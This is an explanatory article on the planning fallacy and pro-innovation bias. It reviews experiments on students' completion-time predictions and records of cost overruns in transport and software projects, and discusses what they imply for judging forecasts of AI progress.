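# Planning fallacy and pro-innovation bias in forecasts of AI progress

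## What the two biases are and how a forecast can be tested for them

The planning fallacy, which psychologists described in the 1970s, is people's tendency to predict that a task of their own will take less time than similar tasks took before, even when they know how long those took. Pro-innovation bias is the assumption that everyone should adopt a new technology, quickly and unchanged, which leads people to overlook its limits, harms and failures. The idea comes from research on how new products and practices spread among farmers, doctors and other groups. Neither idea was developed for artificial intelligence (AI), but forecasts of AI are an obvious place to look for both. Many of the forecasters build the technology or hope for it, and some of them confidently predicted advances by dates that have passed without those advances. However, AI systems have also done some things years before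 other forecasters thought possible.

### The planning fallacy

The term "planning fallacy" comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Department of Defense that became a journal article in 1979, they observed that scientists and writers are notoriously prone to underestimate how long a project will take, despite long experience of missing their own schedules. They attributed some of this to wishful thinking, but the error is also common when people are penalized for underestimating.

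*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) distinguishes the planning fallacy from a generally optimistic outlook. People who commit the fallacy believe their current prediction is realistic while also believing that most of their past predictions were too optimistic. The paper's example is an academic who carries a stuffed briefcase home on Friday, intending to finish everything in it, although she knows she has never got beyond the first job or two on previous weekends.

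The term has since grown. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, credits Dan Lovallo and Kahneman with a broader version, published in 2003, in which people underestimate the costs, completion times and risks of the actions they plan and overestimate the benefits. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, calls this the planning fallacy "writ large", and a footnote in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018) traces the widening through several publications up to 2017. (The seed was there early, since Kahneman and Tversky had already mentioned cost alongside duration.)

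Under the narrow definition, only someone with a task to finish and a record of similar tasks can commit the planning fallacy. Under the wide one, a ministry that expects too much from an AI tutoring scheme also commits it, so the term overlaps with pro-innovation bias. The narrow definition is easier to test because a project either meets its completion date or misses it, while people can argue about a benefit for years.

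### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky blamed the planning fallacy on neglect of how similar cases turned out. They called forecasting from the details of the case at hand the internal approach, and forecasting from the outcomes of similar cases the external approach. Later writers call these the "inside view" and the "outside view". The academic with the briefcase takes the inside view when she lists the jobs, allots a few hours to each and finds that they fit into a weekend. She would take the outside view if she ignored the contents of the briefcase and asked how many jobs she finished on each of the last ten weekends.

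The inside view tends to produce dates that are too early, partly because risks that look negligible individually add up. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather holds and so on. Suppose there are ten independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of causing a delay. The chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Planners who know this often add some slack, but Kahneman and Tversky argued that it is rarely enough because the padded figure stays too close to the original one.

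In the best-known illustration, which Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*, he assembled a team in the 1970s to write an Israeli high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year of Friday meetings, the members felt they were making good progress. In Flyvbjerg's account, each of them then wrote down how many months the project still needed, and the answers ran from 18 to 30. A colleague asked one member, an expert on curriculum development, how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. He said that about 40% had given up and that none of the others that he could recall had finished in under seven years. He also judged the present team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result. This is a single anecdote told by a participant, but the expert made both forecasts from knowledge he already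 had, and he gave the more accurate one only when asked about other teams.

An outside view need not throw away what the forecaster knows about the case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the average of a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, and moving from there towards the forecaster's hunch only as far as such hunches have proved reliable:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (hunch − class average)

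Here r ranges from 0, for hunches unrelated to outcomes, to 1, for perfect ones. In their example, a publisher expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, but similar novels sell 4,000 on average. She believes she could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which gives an r of about 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

The first difficulty in applying this method to AI is choosing a reference class. Past promises about AI, past general-purpose technologies and past trends in computing are all candidates, and they may give different forecasts. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that some questions are nearly unique, and their examples were technological: the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukemia. They also granted that their procedure would almost never predict an outcome beyond anything seen before.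 They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly declaring many others exceptional. This reply is stronger for a publisher with hundreds of novels than for someone forecasting a single technology, where the dispute is largely over whether this is the exceptional case.

### Pro-innovation bias

Everett Rogers, a leading scholar of how innovations spread, named pro-innovation bias as one of the most serious shortcomings of his field. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983), he defined it as the implication in most such research that all members of a social system should adopt an innovation, that it should spread faster, and that people should neither reject it nor re-invent it, meaning alter it to suit themselves. Researchers seldom stated this assumption openly, which he thought made it more dangerous. He attributed the bias partly to who paid for the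 studies and partly to the fact that failed innovations leave little evidence behind.

The field's vocabulary shows its pro-innovation bias. *The Somewhat Flawed Theoretical Foundation of the Extension Service* (2003), an article about agricultural advice to American farmers, points to the standard labels for early and late adopters, which range from "innovators" to "laggards". A farmer who carefully assesses a machine, decides that it suits only bigger farms and declines to buy it is labelled a laggard, even if the decision is sound.

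Rogers was criticising researchers who studied innovations that had already spread, so applying his term to forecasters extends it. Thurner (2018), reviewing *Critical studies of innovation*, extends it in the same direction by using it for hopes and euphoria about innovation that often arise without supporting evidence. In AI, the bias would show in forecasts that treat every non-user as a future user, count the people who start using a tool but leave out those who stop, or assume that a firm will get the promised gain without rearranging its work. Enthusiasm alone does not show bias. Hybrid corn, the subject of the study that founded the field, was profitable for the Iowa farmers who planted it, and the bias lay in treating all later innovations as if they were like it.

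### Two meanings of "optimism" and three things to forecast

People call a forecaster an AI optimist either for expecting powerful AI early or for expecting it to be good. The planning fallacy, in its narrow sense, concerns the first expectation, and pro-innovation bias mostly concerns the second.

A forecaster can expect powerful AI soon and still think it dangerous. Paul Christiano, who helped to introduce the training technique behind modern chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is one example. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him telling a Toronto audience that there is "really no evidence" of a slowdown coming in the next four years. In the same lecture he put the risk of an AI takeover within three years at "high". Those are very short timelines (a timeline is a forecast, usually a spread of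 probabilities, of when AI will reach some milestone). If he turns out to be wrong about the dates, pro-innovation bias will be a poor explanation, because he is warning of a danger. Conversely, someone may think that powerful AI is fifty years off and expect it to cure most diseases when it comes.

A second source of confusion is what is being forecast. What AI systems can do, how widely people use them and what good or harm follows are separate questions, and a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about another. A system may pass a medical exam years before hospitals buy it, and hospitals may buy it without patients living any longer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) treats these questions separately, with monthly forecasts of AI's capabilities, adoption and impact from a panel of 339 experts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update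 Their AI Timelines*, the organisers describe a later round that also surveyed members of the public and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. It included separate questions on AI's effect on society by 2040, the arrival of AGI and near-term progress in "time horizon".

Forecasts of AI capability often use the terms benchmark, time horizon and AGI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A system's time horizon, a measure associated with the evaluation group METR, is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A system with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds on about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours, however long the system itself runs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most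 intellectual work, but definitions differ enough that two people who both predict "AGI by 2035" may be predicting different events.

### Builders and observers

It is hard to attribute any bad AI forecast to the planning fallacy, because the evidence for the fallacy comes from people predicting their own tasks. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when somebody else would finish, the observers instead overestimated how long the work would take.

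Many AI forecasts come from observers. A professor who answers a survey about when machines will write a best-selling novel is usually not building such a machine. If the laboratory result carries over, which is a guess, observers should lean towards dates that are too late. The head of an AI company who announces that the next model will be ready by summer is predicting his own task, so the classic planning fallacy applies to him directly. Many forecasters fall between the two. An engineer at a leading AI laboratory who gives a date for AGI is forecasting the combined output of many organisations, most of them competitors, and her own plans cover only a small part of it.

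Builders also have an incentive to make optimistic forecasts. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) argues that many optimistic forecasts for big projects are deliberate distortions made to win approval or money, which he calls strategic misrepresentation. He and Kahneman debated this and eventually agreed that both unintentional bias and deliberate distortion play a part, and that distortion matters more as the stakes and political pressure rise. Both the stakes and the pressure are high for an AI company raising billions of dollars.

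### Telling bias from bad luck

A single missed forecast looks the same whether the forecaster was biased or something unlikely happened. Detecting bias requires averaging the errors of many forecasts while keeping track of their direction. The signed error of a date is the forecast date minus the actual one, so a negative number means the forecast was too early. If two forecasters each miss by two years every time, they are equally inaccurate, but their signed errors can still differ. One is early as often as late, so her signed errors average zero. The other is always early, so his average −2, which shows a bias. Flyvbjerg used the same reasoning to argue that poor data and crude models don't explain the errors in transport project forecasts, because errors from those causes should scatter around zero and the actual errors don't.

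Forecasts can become much less biased without becoming more accurate. Buehler and colleagues asked students when they would hand in their theses. The students' best guesses were on average 21.6 days too early. When they assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, their forecasts were on average only 6.9 days too early. But the typical size of the miss, ignoring direction, was about the same (22.6 days against 23.2).

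Those averages also leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so the true bias was larger. This problem is severe for AI forecasts. When a milestone is overdue, the error is still growing and its final size is unknown. Until the forecast date passes, the only error that can show up is that the milestone arrived earlier than forecast.

One very large error can distort an average, so medians are often safer to use. A forecaster's median date is the one she thinks the event is as likely to come before as after. If her medians are sound, about half of the events should come after them, so one late event is almost no evidence of bias. Nine or more late events out of ten would be much stronger evidence, because with sound medians and independent events that would happen only about once in a hundred tries. But ten AI forecasts that all depend on the same supply of chips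 are far from independent, so the evidence would be weaker than that figure suggests. It also matters what people mean by "my date is 2030", because some mean the single most likely year. When a forecast has a long tail of later possibilities, that year usually falls before the median, and the event will then come after it more often than not even if the forecast is unbiased.

Calibration tests whether events happen as often as a forecaster's stated confidence implies. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Kahneman and Tversky described a version for quantities, in which people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true answer. About 2% of the true answers should fall outside these ranges, but studies typically found that more than 25% did. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature did far better, which Kahneman and Tversky attributed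 to making the same sort of forecast repeatedly and learning the result each time. Nobody gets that kind of practice with AGI. Overconfidence is also a separate fault from expecting things too early, since an event can happen either before or after a range that is too narrow.

If all these tests show that an AI forecaster consistently predicts arrival dates that are too early, they establish a bias but don't identify which one. Attributing the error to the planning fallacy in the strict sense would also require evidence that the forecaster was predicting their own project and knew how long similar projects had taken. Pro-innovation bias can't be detected from arrival dates. Testing for it requires comparing a record of what people expected a technology to do for its users with how many people adopted it, how many altered or abandoned it, and what they gained.

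## Experiments on how people predict their own completion times

Experimenters can check whether a task was the forecaster's own, what the forecaster knew about earlier tasks, and when the work ended. These facts are usually unknown for public forecasts. Most of the evidence for the planning fallacy comes from experiments like these, and most participants were students with small tasks to do.

### Theses, bicycles and a computer tutorial

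In the first of five studies by Buehler and colleagues, an interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Ontario who were close to finishing their theses and asked each for a best-guess, a best-case and a worst-case completion date. The course coordinator recorded when the theses arrived.

| Forecast | Average prediction | Students who had finished by their predicted date |
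|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students who finished took 55.5 days on average. The best guesses were much closer to the best case than to the worst, and fewer than half of the students met even their worst-case date. The guesses still had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who predicted a late finish tended to finish later than the others.

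A thesis is a large and unfamiliar job, so the next study used ordinary ones. Each of 104 students named a school assignment and some other task, such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning an apartment, that they meant to finish within a week. On average, they expected the schoolwork to take 5.8 days, but it took 10.7. They expected the other tasks to take 5.0 days, but those took 9.2. The students were on average 74% sure of finishing the schoolwork by the date they gave, but only 37% of the assignments were done by then. The researchers had told half of the students that they would compare the predictions with the results. These students were just as optimistic as the rest, so they were probably not just trying to look diligent.

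Deadlines influenced when students finished their schoolwork more than their predictions did. For work with a due date, the deadline was 12.9 days away on average, and students predicted they would finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. About 80% met the deadline, although most missed the date they had predicted.

### What people think about when they predict

Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. Of the recorded thoughts, 71% were plans for the work and only 3% were about what might go wrong. Another 7% were about past projects, nearly all of them successes. Yet most students could recall a similar project that had run late when the researchers later asked for one. They tended to blame their own lateness on temporary, unusual causes, more than they did when explaining a friend's. People who explain a past delay this way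 can ignore it when they plan the next project.

These recordings don't prove that neglecting the past causes the error. The students who mentioned past projects did not predict measurably better, though there were too few of them to test this well. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 123 students had to complete a computer tutorial, about an hour's work, within one or two weeks. A control group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, then worked out the date they would finish the tutorial if they behaved as usual, and described a plausible way that could happen.

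The control group predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. Students who recalled the past did little better, predicting 5.3 days and taking 6.3. Those who had to connect their past to the present task predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% of them finished on time, compared with 29% of the control group.

This is the best-known evidence that an outside view removes the bias, but predictions were still typically off by about two days in all three groups, because the students who connected past and present finished later than predicted about as often as they finished earlier. Buehler and colleagues also acknowledged that the exercise might have worked only by making students imagine things going worse. The students recalled usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but they finished the tutorial several days before it, so forecasts based on their memories alone would have been much too pessimistic.

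Another remedy, which doesn't draw on past experience, is to plan from the goal back to the present. In the experiments reported in *Backward planning*, people who did this predicted later completion times than people who planned forwards, and in one experiment their predictions were also less biased.

### Predicting for somebody else

Another 123 students each predicted when one member of the tutorial's control group would finish. They knew that person's deadline and prediction, and some also saw the person's plans, recollections of past assignments, or both. On average, the people doing the tutorial predicted they would take 5.5 days and took 6.8, so their predictions were 1.3 days too early. The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, which was 1.7 days too late, and were no more accurate than the people doing the tutorial.

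Nearly half of the observers mentioned the other person's past, compared with 2.4% of people predicting their own completion times. But even observers who saw only the plans predicted 8.0 days, so knowledge of the past explains only part of the difference. Observers were also about four times as likely to think of possible obstacles. However, observers may not always be pessimistic. Buehler and colleagues pointed out that observers who rely on a person's record will predict too early a date if the present task takes longer than the earlier ones did.

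In other experiments, the gap between the predictions of doers and observers has shrunk or reversed. People who had to build a computer stand predicted about the same time for themselves as others predicted for an average person. Highly experienced users of a voicemail system predicted shorter times for novices than the novices predicted for themselves, perhaps because the experienced users had forgotten how hard the system was to learn.

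Observers also underestimated how long teams would take. Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012) had teams build a Lego model and added up the minutes worked by all the members. Pairs expected to need 23 minutes in total and took 36, while teams of four expected 30 and took 53. Everyone underestimated how much time members of a larger team spend coordinating, outside judges most of all. Teams of four exceeded the judges' predictions by 140%, and pairs by 45%.

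### Rival explanations

Wishful thinking could also make predictions too early. Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald tested this in 1997 by promising some people money for finishing a task quickly. These people underestimated their times by more than people who were promised nothing, and they paid less attention to past experience. Wishful thinking and neglect of the past therefore partly overlap as explanations, since wanting to finish early seems to be one reason people concentrate on their plans. A Colby College psychology blog describes a later experiment consistent with this, in which people who pictured the task from an onlooker's perspective thought of more setbacks and focused less on their wish to be done.

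Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed in 2005 that people do consult their memories of past tasks, but remember the tasks as having taken less time than they did. If so, people should not underestimate unfamiliar tasks, whereas if the bias comes from ignoring memories, they should underestimate those tasks the most. Students in San Diego who had not yet folded three origami rabbits expected to need a median of 20 minutes and took a median of 11. Others, asked only after folding them, thought they had taken 10 minutes when they had taken 13.5. In a second experiment, students who had already folded three rabbits underestimated the time for three more by about as much as others underestimated the time they had just spent.

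If prediction errors come from misremembering how long past tasks took, accurate records should reduce them. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) gave people true past durations, either their own or other people's, and their predictions became more accurate in all three experiments. The tutorial experiment reduced the bias without improving accuracy. However, in a later experiment by other researchers, feedback about previous durations did not change the bias.

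The memory account explains predictions of work hours better than predictions of delivery dates. The tutorial took about an hour, so students who finished it days late had presumably started late. They also remembered finishing past tasks closer to the deadline than they finished this one, so relying on memory should have made their predictions too late, not too early. In *From Origami to Software Development*, a review of research on time predictions, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012) criticize many studies for not distinguishing work hours from delivery dates. An AI timeline is a predicted date, which depends on when people start and what interrupts them as well as on how much work there is.

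Another explanation is that people overlook parts of the task. In 2004 Kruger and Evans asked people how many days their Christmas shopping would take, and those who first listed everyone they had to buy for gave higher estimates. Psychologists call this "unpacking" a task. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, showed that the effect of unpacking depends on which parts come to mind. They asked 152 students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry. Students whose question mentioned italics and boldface gave lower estimates than students whose question mentioned no parts. Those whose question mentioned awkward phonetic characters gave the highest estimates, but these were not reliably higher than the estimates from students whose question mentioned no parts.

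In another of their experiments, students estimated how long they would need to get ready for a date after jogging. They gave longer estimates when reminded about taking off their running clothes than when reminded about putting on the clothes they had chosen. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people imagine what comes after the reminder in more detail than what comes before it. None of the students in these experiments had to do the formatting or get dressed, so we can't tell whether the reminders made their estimates more accurate.

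More recent tests have had mixed results. Carney (2023) found that unpacking raised time estimates only when people attributed the uncertainty to chance. In a 2021 survey experiment with online workers, unpacking a to-do list did not measurably reduce the planning fallacy.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and some probably apply to different tasks. They would call for different remedies in AI forecasting. A laboratory that keeps precise logs can correct its staff's memories of how long past work took, but logs don't remove a financial reward for believing in an early date.

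### Long tasks and short ones

The length of a task also affects how people estimate its duration. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, compared tasks lasting from 1 to 15 minutes. People overestimated the duration of tasks that took less than two minutes and underestimated that of longer ones, both in memory and in prediction. If the underestimate kept growing with task length, predicted completion dates for a thirty-year project would be far too early.

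Many studies report that people underestimate how long large tasks take and overestimate small ones, but Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen argue that this pattern is partly a statistical artifact. Suppose ten equally good workers do the same job and each sensibly predicts 100 hours, but luck makes some take 120 hours and others 80. A researcher who sorts the jobs by actual time will find that the long ones were underestimated and the short ones overestimated, even though all ten were the same job. Sorting jobs by predicted time can create the opposite illusion.

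Experimenters can avoid the problem by setting the size of the task themselves. When they gave people stacks of paper and asked how long counting the sheets would take, predictions were more optimistic for thicker stacks, so some of the effect is real. But whether something counts as long seems to depend on what else is in the set. In one experiment, people saw a circle on a screen and then reproduced how long it had appeared. They made an interval of 847 milliseconds too short when it was the longest in the series and too long when it was the shortest.

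The wording of the question can reverse the pattern. In *To Read Two Pages, I Need 5 Minutes*, Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen asked people how much they could do in a given time instead of how long a given amount would take, and the short periods produced the most optimistic answers. Students given five minutes thought they could read four pages, but students given thirty minutes expected to read only ten. Forecasters of AI face both kinds of question, since they may have to estimate when AI will be able to run a company or what it will be able to do by next year. On this evidence, answers to the second kind of question tend to be optimistic when the period is short.

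These results can't be used to correct AI timelines. The longest predictions in the experiments covered only a few months. Someone forecasting the next thirty years may also be comparing that period with a five-year research grant or with the three centuries since the first steam engines.

The size of the general bias is also in dispute. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found that underestimates outnumbered overestimates in engineering and management research but not in psychology. In a later book, *Time Predictions* (2018), they put the average error at 20–30% and found no overall tendency to underestimate or overestimate, although larger software projects tended to overrun. They suggest laboratory tasks leave little room for surprises. They also note that people are more likely to begin a project if they have underestimated the work, whereas participants in an experiment do the task whatever they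 predicted. This selection effect should be strong wherever research ideas compete for the same money and computers, as they do in an AI company.

### From students to AI laboratories

An engineer who predicts when her laboratory's next AI system will be ready resembles the students. She has a plan, some control over the work and a reason to want it finished soon. She can remember earlier systems that were late, but she can easily attribute each delay to something that won't recur, such as a faulty batch of chips. She also works in a team, and working in a team made the underestimates worse in the Lego experiment.

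Other features of her position should help her. Her employer probably has records of how long earlier systems took, and she may have made the same kind of prediction many times. A public release date may also act as a deadline, and the students met deadlines far more often than they met their own predictions, though a company can meet a deadline by releasing a less capable system. On the other hand, a new way of training an AI system may fail, whereas the students knew that their tasks were possible. It is reasonable to expect her date to be too early, but the experiments don't show by how much. Where Buehler and colleagues reported average times, students took 18% to 86% longer on average than their best guess, unless the researchers made them connect their past to the present task.

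Someone outside the laboratories who predicts when the field will reach AGI has no task to finish, no deadline and no list of earlier AGI projects with their completion dates. Even the observers in the tutorial experiment were much better informed, since they knew the deadline and the other person's prediction, and many also had that person's record. Like the students, such a forecaster may build a forecast as a story in which each step leads smoothly to the next. But people who imagine somebody else's work also think of obstacles more readily, so it isn't clear whether the forecast should be too early or too late. The students who had never folded an origami rabbit expected the job to take nearly twice as long as it did, while the judges of the Lego teams expected four people to need less than half the work they actually needed.

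## Records of finished projects: delays, costs and missing benefits

People in the experiments predicted how long they would take to finish tasks that lasted minutes, days or at most a few months. Records of construction and software projects cover work that took years, and the forecasters were professionals with money at stake. Most of these records cover costs more fully than dates, so they are weaker evidence about AI timelines than their size suggests.

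### Railways, roads and dams

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual construction costs of 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects. The average overrun was 28% across all projects, with averages of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not improved in 70 years.

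In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) found errors in the same direction in a larger set of records, covering 2,062 public investments from 1927 to 2013. They divided each project's actual cost by the estimate used when the decision to build was made, and did the same for benefits, which for roads and railways meant first-year traffic.

| Type | Actual cost ÷ estimate (number of projects) | Actual benefit ÷ estimate (number of projects) |
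|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 (243) | 0.89 (84) |
| Bus rapid transit | 1.41 (6) | 0.42 (4) |
| Rail | 1.40 (264) | 0.66 (74) |
| Tunnels | 1.36 (48) | 0.81 (23) |
| Power plants | 1.36 (100) | 0.94 (23) |
| Buildings | 1.36 (24) | 0.99 (20) |
| Bridges | 1.32 (49) | 0.96 (26) |
| Roads | 1.24 (869) | 0.96 (532) |

Forecasters underestimated costs, on average, for each of the eight project types. (For dams, the paper's text gives an overrun of 85%, but its table gives 96%.) They overestimated benefits less consistently. Railways attracted a third fewer passengers than forecast, but the benefits of roads, bridges and buildings were on average within 4% of their forecasts.

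Forecasts can be close on average and still include large errors in both directions. In Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2013), *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, traffic on 183 road projects averaged 9.5% above the forecast, but half of the forecasts were off by more than 20%. Danish forecasters saw traffic fall after the oil crises of the 1970s, assumed the change would last, and badly underestimated the traffic of the 1980s. Rail forecasts were mostly too high. Passenger numbers on 25 railways averaged 51% below the forecast, or 40% below if two unusual German projects are included.

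There is less evidence on delays. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) gives a preliminary figure that dams took 45% longer than planned on average.

### Software and the long tail

Software projects resemble AI development more closely than dams do. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) lists three earlier surveys of business software, covering 32 to 89 projects each, in which the average delay was 22% or 23%. In Todd Little's study of 106 projects at a single company, projects took on average twice as long as estimated.

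Magne Jørgensen, co-author of *Time Predictions*, co-wrote a study of 42 software projects that suggests moderate overruns in both work hours and delivery dates. Teams that worked through a fixed sequence of stages needed an average of 29% more work hours than estimated, while teams that used more flexible methods needed 9% more. Delivery dates slipped by an average of 15% and 10% respectively, though the median slip was only 6% in both groups.

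The 2022 paper's archive contains 5,392 information technology projects, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. Overruns and underruns were about equally common, and the median project cost what its planners had estimated. But the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8, because some projects cost far more than estimated. In the most extreme case, a job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

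Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the overruns roughly followed a power law:

share of these projects with a cost ratio above x = (x ÷ 2)^−1.3

By this formula, about 41% of these projects cost more than four times the estimate and 12% more than ten times. Overruns beyond tenfold were even more common in the data than the formula implies. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that these overruns occur because software components depend on one another, so one faulty part forces changes in many others. Their computer simulation showed that this could produce a similar pattern of overruns, but they did not trace the cause in the projects themselves.

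These IT estimates have no bias at the median, but a firm that budgeted for many such projects by adding up the estimates would run out of money. The true record is probably worse, because the archive leaves out cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to share data.

### A plan that runs late without any optimism

A few very bad outcomes can also make a schedule too short when every estimate in it is sound. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each of which must finish before the next begins, and each step is as likely to take less than a month as more. The durations follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve, here with a standard deviation (sigma) of 1. About two-thirds of the time, a step takes between 0.37 and 2.7 months. It can never save more than a month, but it can easily lose two or three, so its mean is higher than its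 median:

mean of one step = median × e^(sigma² ÷ 2) = 1 × e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 months

expected total = 10 × 1.65 ≈ 16.5 months

A planner who adds up the ten medians will promise to finish in 10 months. If the steps are independent, the chance of doing so is about 13%, and the median finishing time is about 15 months. The error comes from adding medians, which do not sum the way means do, and not from optimism about any step.

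The size of the gap depends on how uncertain the steps are. With a sigma of 0.5, the expected total would be only 11.3 months. The chance of finishing on time also depends on whether the steps vary independently. If a single cause, such as staffing, stretched or shrank all ten steps by the same factor, the expected total would still be 16.5 months, but the plan would finish within 10 months half of the time.

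In the example with independent steps, 87% of plans run late, nearly the same as the share of transport projects that went over budget. A high rate of overruns therefore does not by itself show that planners were optimistic. But someone who had seen several such plans take 15 months and still promised the next one in 10 would be committing the planning fallacy, even if the original mistake was arithmetic.

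### Optimism, misrepresentation and selection

Estimates for individual projects can also be too low for reasons unrelated to adding medians. An engineer may be optimistic and believe her low figure, or a promoter may hide a more realistic figure to win approval, which is called strategic misrepresentation.

Selection can produce the same overruns without optimism or dishonesty. Suppose a ministry can build one of ten railways, each of which would cost £100 million. Honest engineers estimate the costs, and their errors average zero, with a standard deviation of £20 million. If the ministry picks the railway with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about £69 million, and the railway will overrun by about 45%. The other nine estimates would have been slightly too high on average, but nobody will find out because those railways won't be built. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that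 such selection could bias their records even if every estimate was honest, and that correcting for it statistically is difficult and sometimes impossible.

Selection weakens the 2002 argument by Flyvbjerg and colleagues that lying was the main cause. They reasoned that honest errors would scatter around zero, but this does not hold for selected projects. They also rejected optimism as an explanation, arguing that a whole profession would surely have learned from its mistakes in 70 years. However, experience need not remove a selection effect unless estimates become more precise or the people choosing projects allow for it. The students who could remember missing their own deadlines still predicted early dates, which is another reason to doubt that optimism would have disappeared.

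The best evidence for misrepresentation is what planners have admitted. In the 1980s the transport scholar Martin Wachs interviewed American officials, consultants and planners, who told him they had to "cook" forecasts until the numbers satisfied their superiors. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) quotes a planner from a later set of interviews who said that planners often know a budget is too low but also know that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. These statements show that the practice exists but not how much of the average overrun it causes, and Wachs himself described most of his evidence as circumstantial.

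Comparing roads with railways doesn't separate the causes either. The 2002 paper suggests that road estimates may be more accurate because American states receive most of their highway money by formula, whereas rail projects compete for grants. But competition both rewards misrepresentation and strengthens selection. Separating the two would require other records. A gap between a promoter's private and published estimates would point to misrepresentation, while low estimates for projects that faced no competition and gained nothing from a low figure would point to optimism. Estimates for rejected projects would help to measure selection. The causes are also hard to separate when an AI company misses a date that it announced while raising money.

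### Where an overrun begins

In 2018 Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two academics in Australia, published an attack on Flyvbjerg's 2002 study. They accepted that overruns are common but thought he had exaggerated their size and misidentified their causes. *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (Forster, 2018) covers their objections and Flyvbjerg's first response.

Much of the dispute over cost overruns is about which budget to measure from. Flyvbjerg uses the budget when the decision to build is made, while Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget when contracts are signed, because the design is usually more complete by then. Suppose a city approves a tram at £500 million, signs contracts for £650 million and eventually pays £700 million. The overrun is 40% of the approved budget, but less than 8% of the contract budget.

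Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that early budgets are hard to compare because governments require different amounts of detail before approving a project. They also attributed most overruns to changes in scope, or what the project includes. If a city adds safety barriers to its tram after approving it, the first budget was for a tram without them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the contract budget is the right baseline for judging a contractor, but that comparing the final cost with the earlier budget shows whether the people who approved the project knew what it would cost. They also argued that scope changes are so common that planners should expect them.

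The case for measuring overruns from the first forecast is persuasive when people used that forecast to make decisions. But bias may not explain the whole cost increase, because officials sometimes change a project's scope to improve it, knowing that it will cost more. A similar choice of which forecast to measure from arises with AI. A company that revises its date every year may be only slightly late by its latest forecast and several years late by its first.

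The two sides also disagreed about data. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited an Australian study by the Grattan Institute, a think tank, in which only 34% of 836 projects exceeded their budgets. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the institute assumed no early overrun in the 68% of projects for which it lacked early costs, and it removed 56 projects with very large overruns from its main dataset. Among 51 projects whose records the institute had collected itself, 65% went over budget, and the average overrun across all 51 was 52%. Love's own earlier study of 58 Australian projects had found overruns in 95% of them, even when measured from the contract.

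Both sides agree that the 258 projects in the 2002 study are not a representative sample. Flyvbjerg expects the true overruns to be larger, since well-managed projects are more likely to keep and release good records. But some other researchers have found smaller overruns. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013), a review of explanations for overruns, includes a study by Odeck with an average overrun of 7.9% and a Dutch study in which costs were 0% to 20% above the estimates. The evidence that large transport projects tend to cost more than planned is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular size of overrun.

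The argument continued in 2019, when Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui contended in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the evidence for the planning fallacy as an explanation of overruns came from flawed methods. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019) replied in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era* that the critics had not addressed 13 of the 14 statistical errors pointed out to them.

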